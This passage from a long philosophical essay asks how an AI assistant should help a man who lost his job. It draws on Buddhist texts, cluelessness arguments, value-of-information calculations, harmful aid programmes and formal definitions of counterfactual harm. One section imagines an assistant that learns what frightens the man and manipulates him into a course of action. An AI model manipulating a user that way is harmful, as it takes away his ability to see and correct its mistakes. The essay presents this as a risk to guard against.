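His further suggestion, that mindfulness makes people accept bad conditions, needs its own evidence. A trial could test it by counting how many people claimed benefits or joined a union after a mindfulness course, compared with a control group. Mindfulness doesn't have to have that effect. The Buddha tells the story of the negligent king to monks he has just advised to practise it. Purser doesn't want to abolish mindfulness either. In The Irish Times' *Has mindfulness become just another wing of capitalism?*,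 he says that suffering often shows what needs changing both in the world and in how people respond to it.

### Can an institution be greedy?

Buddhists call greed, ill will and delusion the "three poisons" because actions that come from them lead to suffering. In *The Three Poisons, Institutionalized*, the philosopher and Zen teacher David Loy claims that the present economic system institutionalises greed, militarism institutionalises ill will and the corporate media institutionalise delusion. He adds that an institution's motivations can differ from those of the people who work for it.

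Loy's claim makes sense as a claim about causes, even though a company has no feelings and cannot crave anything as a person does. Suppose that the man's manager liked him and dismissed him only because head office had ordered every branch to cut a tenth of its staff. A kinder manager would not have saved his job, but removing the order might have. So the cause is the order and whatever rewards the company for giving it. This test works for one company, but it is much harder to apply to "the economic system", because nobody can replace the whole system and leave everything else unchanged.

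In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, the philosopher Peter Hershock (2025) takes a similar view of the businesses behind AI, arguing that companies that profit from capturing people's attention use algorithms to reinforce craving. He offers no data, but his argument suggests that if the maker of the man's assistant earns more when the man returns each night, its business model could be one of the social causes of the man's question.

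Loy does not think changing institutions is enough. According to a Digital Podcast summary of one of his lectures, reformers who have not worked on their own greed and ill will may replace "one gang of thugs with another". This is the usual Buddhist reply to purely social explanations, and the story of the king partly supports it. In the story, the king's choices made his subjects poor, and their choices then made the country more violent.

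### How strong is the loop?

Poverty can cause depression and depression can reduce income, so a small setback might grow. Suppose that a 1 per cent fall in income lowers well-being by $a$ per cent, and that a 1 per cent fall in well-being lowers income by $b$ per cent. The first loss of income then causes a further loss of $ab$ per cent, which causes another of $(ab)^2$ per cent, and so on. If $ab$ is less than 1, the total loss in per cent is:

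$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

If $ab$ is 0.5, the total loss levels off at twice the original loss. If $ab$ is 1 or more, the losses keep growing until something else stops them, and a person could be trapped in poverty.

Haushofer (2019) estimated $a$, the effect of income on well-being, from a Kenyan experiment in which 503 poor families received cash and 432 did not. Several estimates were around 1, especially for the larger payments, so whether there is a trap depends largely on $b$. The Goa results suggest that $b$ may be modest, since patients stayed well for a year but the gain in working days did not clearly last. Orkin and Ridley also report that the benefits of cash usually fade slowly, whereas in a runaway loop they would grow. For most people the loop probably makes hardship worse without making it inescapable. Relieving either poverty or depression should help,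 but a person who is both poor and depressed may need help with both.

### A benefits claim or help with self-blame?

If the man who lost his job is short of money and may be entitled to benefits, the assistant should start with that. It can ask whether he has claimed, when the rent is due and how long his savings will last. A late claim may cost him money he cannot recover, whereas a conversation about blame can usually wait a day. If he asks his question mostly on days when a bill arrives, that is another reason to suspect that worry about money prompts it.

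Help with self-blame should come first if his finances are secure, perhaps because he received a good severance payment or his wife earns enough. It should also come first if self-blame stops him from claiming. He may feel he doesn't deserve the money, or be too ashamed to tell an official that he was dismissed. Ridley and colleagues note that depression can make people think worse of themselves, avoid active choices and give up more easily when looking for work. A link to the claim form would do little for someone in that state, but filling in the first page with him might help.

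The two kinds of help can overlap. If his employer closed the whole site, pointing this out accurately identifies a social cause and gives him a good reason not to blame himself. If he was dismissed for missing deadlines, the assistant should not blame the economy to make him feel better. In some countries, the reason for a dismissal also affects which benefits a person can claim, so the assistant needs to know what happened.

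Benefits may stop an unemployed man worrying about the rent but still leave him without colleagues or a reason to get up. If he keeps asking for help after the money arrives, an AI assistant should not assume that the remaining problem is psychological. He may need help finding work, or something useful to do in the meantime.

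## How much must a helper know before acting?

The assistant needs to know why the man lost his job, whether he can pay the rent and what he is really asking for. Finding out takes time, and he is awake and miserable now. A helper who waits until everything is clear will never help him, but acting on the first plausible guess may make things worse for him. Buddhist texts contain arguments both for acting on limited knowledge and for learning more first.

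### The arrow and the leaves

The *Cula-Malunkyovada Sutta*, translated by the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu, contains the best-known argument that limited knowledge is enough to act on. A monk named Mālunkyaputta threatens to leave the order unless the Buddha tells him whether the cosmos is eternal, whether it is finite, whether the soul and the body are the same, and whether a Buddha exists after death. The Buddha compares him to a man who is shot with a poisoned arrow and dies because he won't let the surgeon remove it until he knows the archer's clan, height and home village, what the bowstring was made of and which bird the feathers came from.

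Besides citing the shortage of time, the Buddha says that ageing, death and sorrow exist whether or not the cosmos is eternal, and he teaches how to end them here and now. The treatment is the same either way, so Mālunkyaputta loses nothing by not knowing the answer.

A question matters if its answer could change how the helper acts. In the Buddha's parable of the poisoned arrow, the wounded man asks, among other things, whether the arrow is barbed. A surgeon would need to know that, because pulling a barbed arrow straight out tears the flesh. Similarly, an AI assistant helping a distressed worker doesn't need his manager's name, but it does need to know if he is behind on his rent.

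In another discourse, which Thanissaro Bhikkhu translates in *Simsapa Sutta*, the Buddha picks up a few leaves in a forest and asks his monks whether there are more in his hand or on the trees. He compares what he has taught to the handful, and what he knows but has not taught to the leaves on the trees. He left the rest out because it does not lead to awakening. Tan (2007), in *Siṁsapā Sutta*, quotes the scholar K. N. Jayatilleke's reading that the Buddha claimed to know much more than he taught, but not to know everything.

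Neither simile shows that a *helper* can manage with little knowledge. The man with the arrow is the patient, and his surgeon presumably knows a good deal about wounds. The Buddha compared what he taught to a handful of leaves, and what he knew to the leaves of a whole forest. Similarly, a doctor can explain a course of antibiotics in a minute only because she spent years learning which illnesses they don't treat.

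A third discourse, the *Sunakkhatta Sutta* (vipassana.info), describes the surgeon's work. The arrow stands for craving, the poison for ignorance, and the surgeon's probe for mindfulness. The surgeon has to search the wound for the arrowhead before he pulls anything out. He also has to know about aftercare, because the patient must take things slowly until the wound has healed, even after the poison is out.

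### Counting insects

Dharmakīrti, who traced craving to the belief in a self, asked what a guide must know. He was answering the Mīmāṃsakas, Brahmanical philosophers who held that only the Vedas could be an authority on religious duty. They believed that the Vedas had no human author and that any human author could be wrong. The Buddha was human, so they saw no reason to trust him more than anyone else.

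In *Is the Buddha Like "a Man in the Street"?*, Pecchia translates Dharmakīrti's reply from the second chapter of his main work, the *Pramāṇavārttika*. Dharmakīrti argues that people look for a teacher who knows because they fear an ignorant one will mislead them, so they should examine what the teacher knows about the things they have to practise. He asks what use the teacher's complete knowledge of the number of insects is to them. For Dharmakīrti, an authority is someone who can tell people what to give up, what to take up, and how to do both. These are usually read as the four truths.

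Later Buddhist philosophers had separate words for these two kinds of knowledge. Pecchia notes that Sara McClintock translates them as "practical omniscience" and "full-blown omniscience". The distinction is useful when choosing a human or artificial adviser, because an AI that can answer questions on every subject may still not know what would help a man who can't sleep.

But the goal determines which facts are relevant. A health officer who wants to rid a village of malaria does count insects. Dharmakīrti's guide has one goal, liberation, and, if the second noble truth is right, one main cause to deal with. A helper who must also help with rent, illness and loneliness needs to know far more, and often can't tell in advance which facts will matter. Dharmakīrti is right that we should judge a helper by its relevant knowledge, but that knowledge may still be vast.

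He also argues, later in the same chapter, that compassion itself drives the search for causes. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A compassionate person wants to end suffering, so he works at finding the means.
2. He can't explain to others a goal, or a way of reaching it, that is hidden from himself.
3. He therefore investigates the cause of suffering, using reasoning and scripture.
4. He sees that the effect will not stop while its cause remains, so he looks for something that counteracts the cause.
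5. He practises many methods over a long time, until the merits and faults of each become clear to him.

If this is right, "dumb compassion", the eagerness to help without insight, shows too little compassion as well as too little insight, because someone who cared enough would have found out what they needed to know. The fourth step is also sound causal reasoning, and the fifth reflects the fact that a helper learns what a method does by trying it.

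The first step, from compassion to investigation, is the weak point, because the wish to end suffering can also make a helper impatient. Reassurance relieves the man within minutes, whereas finding out why he keeps asking may take weeks and upset him in the meantime. Compassion leads to investigation only if the helper cares about his distress next month as well as tonight. Dharmakīrti could assume this longer concern because his model was a bodhisattva who spends many lives preparing to help, but an AI designer would have to build it in.

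As Pecchia explains, Dharmakīrti thought that a person could get rid of the defilements that cause suffering and still be unclear when explaining the path to others. He thought only someone who had practiced longer and removed the last traces of imperfection could teach it perfectly.

### Fitting the help to the person

Even a clear explanation may not suit a particular listener. Buddhists see the Buddha as a "spiritual friend" who, in Pecchia's account, teaches in the way that best suits the disciple's disposition. The ten powers that the Pāli Canon attributes to him include knowing people's inclinations and how far their faculties, such as energy and wisdom, have developed. Mahāyāna Buddhism, the later tradition centred on the bodhisattva, uses the term skilful means (*upāya-kauśalya*) for the ability to choose help that suits the person.

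A story in the traditional commentary on the *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's verses, shows why this matters. A goldsmith's son became a monk under Sāriputta, who reasoned that young men are prone to lust and told him to meditate on the repulsiveness of the body. After months the young man had made no progress, so Sāriputta took him to the Buddha. The Buddha saw that he had worked with gold for many lives and gave him a golden lotus to contemplate. The young man became absorbed in it at once, and when it withered he understood that nothing lasts.

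Sāriputta knew the four truths as well as anyone, and his guess was reasonable given what is true of most young men, but it was wrong about this one. A helper who can't see past lives could still have asked the young man what his family did for a living.

The story shows a gap in the argument from limited knowledge, though as a legend it isn't evidence that personalised teaching works better. A guide who knows "the means" in general may not know which means will work for the person in front of him. The disciples in the discourse about the surgeon differ in the same way. Some have their hearts set on material things, others on states of deep meditation and others on nirvana, and they act accordingly.

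### Results that nobody can work out

The tradition also limits what a helper should try to know. In Thanissaro Bhikkhu's translation of the *Acintita Sutta*, the Buddha names four things that would bring "madness & vexation" to anyone who speculated about them: the range of a Buddha's powers, the range of powers a person may gain in deep meditation, the results of kamma, and the world. Thanissaro added "the precise working out of" in brackets before "the results of kamma", with good reason, because the Buddha often spoke about those results in general terms.

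Thanissaro Bhikkhu's *Karma Q&A* compares a deed to a seed. A bitter melon seed will not produce a grape vine. But whether it produces a healthy melon vine depends on the soil, the sun and the rain, and an animal may eat it first. So people can know what kind of result a deed tends to have without being able to predict what it will lead to, or when.

*Mahā Kamma,vibhaṅga Sutta* (Tan, 2003) presents a discourse on why the good sometimes suffer and the bad prosper, which warns against a related mistake. A meditator with supernatural sight sees that someone who killed and stole has been reborn in heaven, and concludes that bad deeds have no bad results. The Buddha accepts what the meditator saw but rejects the conclusion, because the person may have done good deeds earlier or later, and the results of the bad ones may be still to come. This is sensible advice about evidence even without rebirth.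 If one user stops worrying after a week of reassurance, the assistant has learned very little about its effects.

Dharmakīrti regarded the details of kamma, such as which past deed leads to which later result, as "radically inaccessible" to perception and reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011). In his view, people who want to follow the path have to rely on scripture for these details, but scripture is fallible. He also recognised that appealing to such facts is a poor way to justify an ethical position in public debate. An assistant should not tell the man that he lost his job because of something he did in a past life.

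This limit applies only to the moral results of intentional acts, which may come several lives later. It doesn't excuse a helper from checking whether the man slept, asked again the next night or stopped talking to his wife, since anyone can learn these things by asking him.

### If nobody can foresee the consequences, why help?

Modern philosophers have found a similar problem without appealing to kamma. James Lenman, in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who raids a village and, out of compassion, spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman is arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. If that view is correct, sparing her may have been one of the worst acts in history.

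Less dramatic acts have enormous effects too, because small changes in timing affect who is born. If the assistant keeps the man talking for an extra ten minutes, he and his wife may conceive a different child than they otherwise would have. That child will have different descendants, who will do different things for thousands of years. The good the assistant can foresee is tiny compared with these effects.

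An older reply is that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Many do, but changes in who is born tend to spread with each generation.

A better reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out *in expectation*. The extra ten minutes might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but ending the conversation early is just as likely to. If $A$ is helping and $B$ is not helping, and $V$ is the total value of what follows, then:

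$$\mathbb{E}[V(A)-V(B)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{foreseeable difference}] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{unforeseeable difference}]}_{=\,0}$$

Lenman doubts that we can count the unforeseeable effects as zero. Doing so depends on treating possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence either way, and that principle can give contradictory answers if we divide up the possibilities differently. Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), defends the principle for cases like this one, where the possibilities pair off naturally. For every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. This seems right, and it justifies the bandit's mercy, given what he could have known.

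Greaves thinks the serious problem is what she calls complex cluelessness, which arises when there are real reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, and no way to weigh them. Saving lives in a poor country, for example, affects the size of its population, and there are arguments that this will be good in the long run and arguments that it will be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

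An assistant with millions of users may not know whether its long-run effect is good or bad. If people take their worries to it at night, they may burden their families less and be more patient with them in the morning. Or they may stop confiding in other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conversations do 2 units of foreseeable good, and that the long-run effect on families is worth either +100 or −100. If the probability $p$ of the good effect is exactly 0.5, the expected value is 2. But if the evidence only places $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value, $2 + 100(2p-1)$, could be anywhere from −18 to +22.

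A helper could act on the middle of the range, though that choice is as arbitrary as any other. It could also conclude that helping and not helping are both permissible, but that seems too lax when someone is in distress and helping would take little effort. Lenman rejects the idea that ordinary moral reasons depend on an act's total consequences. The bandit had good reason to spare the woman because she would otherwise have died, whatever her descendants did. This explains why we don't blame the bandit, but it doesn't satisfy a compassionate helper, who also wants to prevent later suffering.

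None of these replies is a reason to do nothing. Refusing to help also has unforeseeable effects, and nobody has shown that they are better. The foreseeable good is enough to justify helping one man on one night. When a policy affects millions of families, the company that runs the assistant can find out whether people who use it confide in others less after a year, and change the policy if they do. The company still won't know how the policy will affect people born in the next century.

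### What is a question worth?

Learning more is often the best response to uncertainty, but it isn't always worth the delay. Decision theorists can calculate how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a choice. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the man's distress comes from rumination (going over the same thoughts again and again) and a 0.4 probability that it comes from debt. The assistant can offer one kind of help tonight. The values below are invented.

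| | Rumination (0.6) | Debt (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on rumination | +4 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Debt adviser | +1 | +3 | 1.8 |
| Best choice if the cause is known | +4 | +3 | 3.6 |

Without asking anything, the assistant should send him to the debt adviser, although debt is the less likely cause. An adviser does some good in either case, whereas advice on rumination harms a man who is in debt, perhaps by persuading him to stop thinking about bills he ought to pay. If the assistant could learn the cause first, it would give the right help each time, for an expected value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.6. The value of knowing the cause is the difference:

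$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_a V(a,c)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_c\big[V(a,c)\big] = 3.6 - 1.8 = 1.8$$

Here $c$ is the cause, $a$ is the help offered and $V(a,c)$ is the value in the table. The assistant learns the cause before choosing in the first term, but has to choose before learning it in the second.

So one question that settled the matter would be worth up to 1.8, as much as the best help available without asking. If waiting for the answer would reduce the benefit by more than that, the assistant should act immediately, as the surgeon does.

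A question rarely identifies the cause with certainty. Suppose the assistant asks him whether money is the problem, and his answer points to the true cause 80 per cent of the time. If he points to rumination, its probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, and advice on rumination becomes the better choice. If he points to debt, sending him to the adviser is still better. Asking raises the expected value to 2.76, so the question is worth 0.96, about half as much as a decisive one. If his answers were right less than about 57 per cent of the time, the question would be worth nothing, because the assistant should send him to the adviser whatever he said. A man who is ashamed of his debts may well say that money is fine, but a specific question such as "When is the rent due, and can you cover it?" is harder to evade.

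The same calculation shows what was wrong with the wounded man's questions. The surgeon will remove the arrow whichever clan the archer belongs to, so both terms are equal and the value of knowing the clan is zero. Knowing whether the arrow is barbed has positive value because it changes how he removes it.

However, the method covers only the causes in the table. If the man is drinking heavily or has become severely depressed, the assistant will calculate carefully but choose between two kinds of help that don't address the cause. Sāriputta had the same problem with the goldsmith's son. An open question such as "What have the last few weeks been like?" might reveal an unlisted cause, but the assistant can't calculate in advance how much that would be worth.

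### The same knowledge can hurt him

If the calculation counts no harm from asking questions, the assistant never has a reason to stop. More information can't lower the expected value of its best choice, because it can always ignore the answer. But the table leaves out the ways that questions can harm the man. He has told a company about his debts, his marriage and what he thinks about at night. He may feel interrogated, and somebody may leak the record. Unless a designer deliberately includes these harms, a helper that wants only to relieve his suffering will pry into everything.

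Other people could use the answers too. A lender who knew that he panics about the rent at eleven at night would know when to offer him an expensive loan. In 2017 *The Australian* reported that an internal Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by their emotional state. The report at least shows that marketers can see a use for such knowledge.

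Even a well-meaning helper may be tempted to manipulate. In the *Lotus Sūtra*, a Mahāyāna scripture that celebrates skilful means, a physician's sons swallow poison, and some are too confused to take the antidote he offers. He leaves home and sends word that he has died. The shock brings them to their senses, they take the antidote, and he comes back. According to the scripture, he is not guilty of lying.

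His trick worked because he knew which loss would move his sons, and if it was justified, that was because he was right about the medicine. An assistant may learn what moves the man long before it knows what is good for him. If it frightens him into seeing a debt adviser when his real trouble is depression, he can't correct the mistake, because he doesn't know what it did or why. If it tells him it suspects money worries, he can say it guessed wrong.

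The arrow simile suggests a partial safeguard. The assistant should ask only questions whose answers could change the help it gives, and tell him why it is asking. European data protection law similarly lets organisations collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. The safeguard would prevent much of the prying but less of the manipulation, because the facts that help most, such as what he is afraid of and when, are also the easiest to exploit. Protecting him from manipulation also requires limits on how those facts are used, such as a ban on using what he has said at night to sell him anything.

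## When does an attempt to help count as harm?

A helper that asks sensible questions and keeps the answers private can still make someone worse off. Two well-meant programmes appear to have done this, and the people who ran them could not have noticed at the time.

### One session after a trauma

From the mid-1980s, counsellors increasingly offered "psychological debriefing" to people who had been through a car crash, an assault or a disaster. In a single session, usually within days of the event, counsellors asked the person to describe what had happened and how it had felt, and explained that such reactions were normal. They hoped to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive the event through flashbacks and nightmares. Some British police forces, and banks in Britain and Australia, made debriefing compulsory.

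*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 trials. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce depression or anxiety. Only two trials followed people for more than a year, and both found signs of harm. In one, debriefed burn patients had 2.5 times the odds of PTSD after 13 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). The other followed up 61 road accident victims after three years. Those who had been very distressed at the start did worse if they had been debriefed, while debriefing made no difference to the rest.

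The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that debriefing doesn't work. In both long trials the debriefing group happened to have the worse injuries, and many people dropped out. Still, Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. That seems right, since nobody should have to undergo a treatment that has no proven benefit and may do damage. They suggest several ways it could have done so:

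- The session makes people relive the event but ends before the distress has time to fade. Therapy for established PTSD also uses painful memories, but it returns to them until they hurt less.
- People who are ashamed of how they behaved may feel worse after describing it.
- Hearing about symptoms may lead people to expect them.
- Some people cope by putting the event out of their minds, and debriefing interferes with that.

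The counsellors did not know how their clients would have fared without them. Many people with early symptoms of PTSD recover within a year without treatment, so a counsellor would have seen clients improve whether or not the session helped.

### Five years of friendly visits

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave far more help. Richard Clark Cabot, a Boston physician, founded it in 1935 to keep boys from turning to crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the participants as 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13 from two Massachusetts cities. The organisers matched the boys in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive help. For about five years, counsellors befriended these 253 boys, visited their families and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The other 253 only supplied information about themselves.

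*A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) traced the men three decades after the programme ended. Those who had received help tended to speak well of it, but they had done worse than the comparison group on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. According to Northeastern University, follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 had found no difference in crime between the groups. By the 1970s, the men who had received help were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, suffered from alcoholism or mental illness, and died before 35.

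McCord compared the groups on many measures, so chance could explain some of the differences. Chance is less likely to explain them all, because the boys were assigned to the groups at random and the differences were in the same direction. She suggested that the boys came to depend on their counsellors and missed them when the programme ended, that the counsellors' values clashed with those at home, and that the boys learned to see themselves as people who needed help. In 1999, Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin reported that the harm was concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, where they may have encouraged one another to misbehave.

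The counsellors could see how each boy was doing, but neither they nor the boy could see how he would have done without counselling. A man with two convictions who remembered his counsellor fondly might well believe that he would otherwise have had five. McCord (2003) later argued that even carefully designed social programmes need rigorous evaluation because they can have toxic effects.

### Harm as a comparison

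Both cases rely on the idea that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. To apply it, a helper has to specify a *default action* to compare against, such as no treatment or the usual treatment.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. For outcomes that can be listed, the harm done by an action is:

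$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

- $a$ is what the helper did, $x$ is the circumstances and $y$ is what happened.
- $\bar a$ is the default action, and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to.
- $P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)$ is the probability that the default would have led to $y^*$, given everything that did happen.
- $U$ is how good the result is for the person.

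Suppose a woman develops PTSD after debriefing. If being well counts as 1 and having PTSD as 0, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she would have stayed well without the session, the expected harm to her is 0.3. If she had stayed well after the session, the harm would be zero. The term beginning with "max" counts only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default, so the chance that the session protected her doesn't cancel the chance that it hurt her. A similar formula measures benefit.

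Before acting, a helper can average the harm over everything that might happen. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected well-being over the default. An agent that maximises only expected well-being will therefore accept ten more units of harm in exchange for ten more units of benefit. To make an agent more careful, they subtract a penalty:

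$$V = U - \lambda h$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets. In a test on a model of an antipsychotic drug, a somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and lost only 2 per cent of the treatment's effect. Those figures depend on a model of how each patient would have done at another dose, which a trial cannot observe.

### Equal averages, unequal harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have been in car crashes and 50 of them would recover within a year without help. A charity can offer either phone calls or group sessions, and 70 would recover in that time with either one.

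| | Phone calls | Group sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without help | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only with help | 20 | 30 |
| Recover only without help | 0 | 10 |
| Do not recover either way | 30 | 20 |
| **Total who recover with help** | **70** | **70** |
| **Total who recover without help** | **50** | **50** |

The phone calls harm nobody. The group sessions help 30 people but prevent the recovery of 10 others who would have recovered without them. With $\lambda = 1$, the phone calls score 0.70 per person and the group sessions score 0.70 − 0.10, or 0.60.

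A randomised trial cannot tell them apart. However large it is, it gives only the two totals at the bottom of the table, which are recovery rates of 50 per cent without help and 70 per cent with help. It cannot give the four rows above them, because nobody can both attend the sessions and stay away.

It does limit what those rows can contain. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits. If $p_0$ is the recovery rate without help and $p_1$ the rate with it, then:

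$$\max(0,\;p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\text{share harmed}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\;1-p_1)$$

Suppose 50 per cent of people would recover without help and 30 per cent would not recover with it. Help harms only the people who belong to both groups, so the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. An average effect of zero does not rule out harm either. In the MYRIAD trial of school mindfulness lessons, for instance, such an average could combine harm to some pupils with benefit to others.

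More information about the people can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 100 live with family, and help raises their recoveries from 40 out of 50 to all 50. Help can't have harmed any of them, since they all recovered. Among the 50 who live alone, recoveries rise from 10 to 20, so help can have harmed at most 10, and the upper limit for the whole hundred falls from 30 to 10. More information can also reveal harm. If recoveries had instead fallen from 40 to 30 among those with family and risen from 10 to 40 among those living alone, the charity would know that it had harmed at least 10 people.

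Otherwise the charity has to assume how a person's result with help relates to her result without it. If help never prevents a recovery, the share harmed is zero. If the two results are unrelated, the share is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. They are probably related in most cases, because a healthy person with good friends is likely to recover either way. That would make the share smaller than 15 per cent, but the trial can't confirm it.

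### Why a score for good outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it scores only the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, ignoring what would have happened otherwise. Most machine learning, including training on users' ratings, uses factual objectives. Richens and colleagues prove that for any such objective, there is some change in conditions after which an agent that maximises it may do needless harm, meaning that another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average.

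The charity example shows why. Suppose a designer knows that the group sessions harm people and takes points off for choosing them. The agent offers phone calls instead, which harm nobody. Then conditions change, so that the phone calls harm 10 people in every hundred and the sessions harm nobody, while 70 still recover with either. The agent still prefers the phone calls, however much new data it retrains on, because the recovery rates haven't changed. If the designer had taken points off for phone calls instead, the agent would have chosen the harmful sessions before the change. If the designer treats the two alike, the agent has no reason to avoid whichever is harmful.

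The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- One agent takes one action, and a causal model describes how outcomes follow from the action, the circumstances and chance.
- No hidden confounder affects both the action and the outcome.
- The person cares about the outcome and not only about which action the agent takes. For the default and at least two other actions, the best result of each must be better than the worst result of any other.
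- The change affects only how actions lead to outcomes. The agent may retrain, but its objective and the default action stay the same.

The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that every change is harmful or that a harmful one is likely. An agent whose objective always favoured the default seems to be a trivial exception. It could do no harm by this definition, because the default is no worse than itself, but it would never help anyone.

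Counterfactual reasoning also solves the problem only if the agent has the right causal model. If the charity's data look the same before and after the change, an agent that uses the harm formula can't detect the change from them either. It needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the sessions work. Someone who knew that the sessions hurt people by making them relive the crash could check whether this still happened. The theorem is a good reason to want an AI that understands mechanisms, but it doesn't show how to build one.

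### Golf clubs, cannonballs and bad advice

A common objection to the comparative account is that it confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that harm is measured against a default, which here is to give nothing. If Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

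The simple comparison also has trouble with backup causes, which would have led to the same loss if the actual cause hadn't. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the man who lost his job that he can't claim benefits. If it hadn't answered, he would have asked on an internet forum and received the same wrong answer. He loses the money either way, so the simple comparison implies that the assistant did him no harm, which is hard to believe.

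Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition designed for such cases. An action harms someone if:

1. the person ends up below a default level of well-being, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call it *strict* harm if, in addition, that alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

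Their test for a cause lets us hold some facts as they actually were. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Similarly, if we hold fixed the fact that the man did not read the forum and remove the assistant's bad advice, he might have claimed the money, so the assistant harmed him.

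Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only the harm the advice does directly to the man, and leaving out its effect on whether he visits the forum. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose which causal paths to count, and so perhaps choose the verdict.

They also object to using a default *action*. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so by the formula there is no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a statement of what the doctor ought to have done. To tell whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare it with no drug.

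That reply works, but it means we can't say whether an act harmed the man until we specify what we are comparing it with. Reassuring him may leave him better off than saying nothing would, but worse off than if he had called his brother, as he would have done without the reassurance. Designers face a similar choice of baseline when they penalise an AI for side effects.

The definition of Beckers and colleagues also requires someone to choose a default level of well-being. They regard this as a strength. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where few people tip, because a waiter there has no reason to expect one.

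Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A soldier is drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot him if his officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But the first sniper did not shoot, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. So under the definition, the officer is to blame. This is a convincing case against allowing any fact at all to be held fixed, though the same freedom gives the right answer about the cannonball.

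The definition can also take too long to compute when there are many variables, since it may require checking a vast number of alternatives and facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small in most cases. That may be true in a court case about one car crash, but an assistant has a huge number of possible replies to choose from. The causal definition seems better suited to assigning blame afterwards, when backup causes matter most, while the expected-harm formula seems better suited to choosing what to do.

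### Should harm count for more than missed benefit?

Some statisticians think that decisions should not depend on individual counterfactuals at all. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud contrast the use of these counterfactuals with an "interventionist" approach, which compares only the average results of each option, as a trial does. They warn that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a policy that gives extra weight to harm.

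Suppose the charity could also offer a retreat. Of every hundred people who attend, 75 recover, but 10 of the others would have recovered without it. With $\lambda = 1$, the retreat scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, so the charity chooses the phone calls, which score 0.70. Five fewer people in every hundred recover because the charity wanted to avoid harming anyone. Sarvet and Stensrud add in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The dispute is about cases like the retreat, where giving harm special weight changes the decision.

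Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give a starker case in *Russian roulette* (2024). A person must fire one of two guns at himself, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer, so he should choose it. Suppose, though, that the six-chamber gun is the default and the two spins are independent. The chance that switching kills him when he would have lived is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. The chance that it saves him when he would have died is 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42. If he gives harm more than 1.2 times the weight of benefit, he should keep the more dangerous gun.

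Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the extra weight but treat each gun as a gamble with a known chance of survival, rather than assume a fixed fact about how the other spin would have come out. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the conclusion is absurd only because of the setting. Suppose that 6/7 of arrested people would avoid rearrest if a court demanded cash bail, and 5/6 if it simply released them. A judge's preference for release would not be absurd, although the probabilities are the same as for the guns. This is a fair reply, but a designer must still work out which settings justify the extra weight.

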